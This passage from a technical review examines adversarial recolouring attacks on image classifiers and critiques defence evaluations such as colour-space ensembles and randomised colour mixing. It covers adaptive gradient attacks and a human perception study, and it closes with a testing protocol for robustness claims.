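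*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, so a defence without a rounding step can still mask gradients.

### An ensemble of colour spaces

*Using an ensemble color space model to tackle adversarial examples* (Gowda and Yuan, 2020) proposed a defence that keeps all the colour in the picture. It first removes noise, then gives RGB, LAB, HSV and YUV versions of the picture to four small networks. It also crops the part of the picture that activates the networks most, enlarges it and classifies it again.

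Converting a picture from RGB to LAB or HSV loses no information beyond rounding error, so the ensemble has no built-in invariance to recolouring. Gowda and Yuan tested it only against pixel noise. Without adversarial training, it scored 71.6% to 79.6% under five white-box attacks on ImageNet pictures, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 4.1% to 25.8%.

These figures are probably far too high. The paper describes no adaptive attack and doesn't explain how the attacks computed gradients through the noise removal, the colour conversions or the cropping. Two of the results also suggest that the attacks weren't working:

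- The ensemble scored 78.3% under a one-step attack and 79.6% under a many-step version, which should be stronger. The many-step attack had a slightly smaller noise limit, but that is unlikely to explain why it did no more damage.
- When the attacker knew the networks' weights but not the defence, one attack left 81.3% accuracy, compared with 79.6% on unattacked pictures.

Some of the comparisons are also weak. Two of the rival defences use quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, and one of them also deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence of this type to zero in 2018. When Gowda and Yuan trained every network on attacked pictures, the ensemble did about one point worse on average than the others.

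An adaptive attack would combine the scores of all four networks and differentiate through the colour conversions. It could treat the noise removal as the identity and recompute the crop at each step. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar retest of a newer ensemble, a network that combines its internal features at several noisy resolutions. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under noise of 8 levels fell from the reported 62% to 11%.

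### Random colour mixing

A defender can try to stop an adaptive attacker by choosing the colour conversion at random each time. The attacker then knows the range of possible conversions but not which one the classifier will use. BaRT includes several such steps. Some convert the picture to grayscale with random channel weights, some mix a random gray image into the colour channels, and others add random noise in HSV, LAB, XYZ or YUV.

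The standard answer is to average the gradient over many random draws. If t₁, …, tₙ are n randomly chosen conversions and ℓ is the attacker's loss, the attacker follows

(1/n) · [∇ℓ(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ℓ(tₙ(x))],

which favours changes that work for most conversions. Such changes are easy to find when the defence mixes channels into gray. As with luma, lightening all three channels equally lightens every mixture by the same amount if the weights are positive and add up to one, so the attacker doesn't need to know them.

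When Sitawarin and colleagues used only the eight random colour-space steps, the network scored 94.4% on unattacked pictures and 0.0% on attacked ones. Random noise was the best single group of alterations, but with it the network scored only 8.4% on attacked pictures.

They also used an automated search to find the most robust combination from 33 kinds of alteration. For Imagenette, the search kept 18 and dropped all eight colour-space alterations, though it kept random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. The table shows the resulting defence's accuracy under each attack.

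| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack, with averaging | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Standard averaged gradient | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Improved averaged gradient | 6.3 | 29.9 |

The improved attack averages the network's raw scores before computing the loss and uses momentum to smooth out randomness in the gradients. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts around groups of layers. It also applies the alterations in the same order for every draw within a step. That change alone cut accuracy under the standard attack on Imagenette from 70.8% to 51.4%.

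AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks, barely affected the Imagenette defence. AutoAttack is designed for networks that always give the same answer for the same picture, and it usually stops attacking a picture after the network's first error. Yet *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found it very effective against a different kind of randomised ensemble. A good score under AutoAttack therefore does not establish that a randomised defence is robust.

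Ordinary adversarial training without randomness left 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10, better than the random defence on both. These experiments used pixel noise, so they don't measure how random mixing would affect ReColorAdv, but they give little reason to prefer random weights to fixed ones.

### Checking that people still see the same object

A test of recolouring also has to confirm that the attacked pictures still show the right object. Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful human study of colour attacks so far, SCOOTER, but it measured whether people notice the changes. Their definition of a successful attack separates noticing the changes from whether people would still give the picture the same label.

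Participants were recruited online and first took a colour vision test with five pictures of hidden digits. Anyone who made a mistake was excluded. In the three experiments on colour attacks, 46 of the 322 people invited failed this test, although all had reported normal colour vision. Some had probably not paid attention. Those who passed then had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs.

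In the main task, each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures, one at a time, on the scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more items checked attention, and anyone who failed two was excluded. 346 participants completed the study, which covered three colour attacks and three attacks based on image-generating diffusion models. The table gives the results for the colour attacks, including Natural Color Fool, which recolours each region with colours drawn from real scenes.

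| Attack | Success against the network (%) | Rating of attacked pictures | Rating of real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation search | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are alike. An attack would pass if the test showed that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differed by no more than 0.2. None of the six attacks passed, and the gaps for the colour attacks were between 2.0 and 2.7.

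The result for cAdv differs sharply from its designers' earlier study, in which people could barely tell cAdv pictures from the originals. One likely reason is that Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, which may take larger changes to fool. The visibility of an attack therefore depends on the defence, so a tester should show people pictures made against the network under test.

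Automatic measures are a poor replacement for human raters. Natural Color Fool had the lowest human rating of the six attacks but the best combined score on eight standard measures of image quality. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did better as a first screen. It negatively rated 89% to 95% of the pictures from the colour attacks, but only 29% of those from one of the diffusion attacks. Screening all 2,966 pictures would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study.

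A tester could check labels by keeping SCOOTER's screening and replacing the rating scale with a list of classes. Each participant would see either the original or the recoloured version of a picture, never both, and choose what it shows. The originals are needed as a control because people also mislabel ordinary photographs. For flower species or tissue samples, the participants would have to be experts.

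If an attack fools the network on 60% of pictures, and people still choose the original label for 90% of those, the attack has succeeded on at least 54% of all the pictures. The true figure could be higher, since a further search might find recolourings of the remaining pictures that fool the network but not people.

### A test protocol

1. Train the defended network alongside an ordinary colour network and one with random hue changes in training, using the same data and architecture. Include an adversarially trained network if the budget allows.
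2. Report accuracy on unaltered pictures for every class. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Related classes, such as fruits, should also be grouped.
3. Choose the pictures to attack at random, not by the network's confidence. Attack the complete system, including its preprocessing, by each route in the table below.
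4. Check for the signs of a failing gradient, and try pictures made against the ordinary network. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. One of Laidlaw and Feizi's networks scored 14.9% under 100 steps of a combined attack and 5.2% under 300.
5. Save the attacked pictures as ordinary image files, reload them and confirm that they respect the attack's limits. An early version of the retest by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues had a bug that made the noise ten times too large.
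6. Have people label a random sample of the successful attacks, with originals as a control.

| Attack route | Search for each picture |
|---|---|
| Hue and saturation of the whole picture | Grid, with a finer grid on a subset as a check |
| One smooth mapping for all colours | ReColorAdv, from several starting points |
| Different colours in different regions | *ColorFool* and cAdv |
| Brightness | Tone curves and uneven lighting |
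| Noise and texture | Noise in luma and in all channels, and tAdv |
| Combinations | Recolouring and noise, optimised together |

For each route, an evaluation should report the percentage of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly on every attempt. It should also report the percentage labelled correctly on every attempt across all the routes, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If a hue search fools the classifier on half of the pictures and tone curves fool it on the other half, accuracy is 50% against each route, but the defence has failed on every picture. For a randomised defence, the evaluation should also state how many times the classifier saw each attacked picture and how many errors counted as a successful attack, because an attacker who can resubmit a picture may need only one error.
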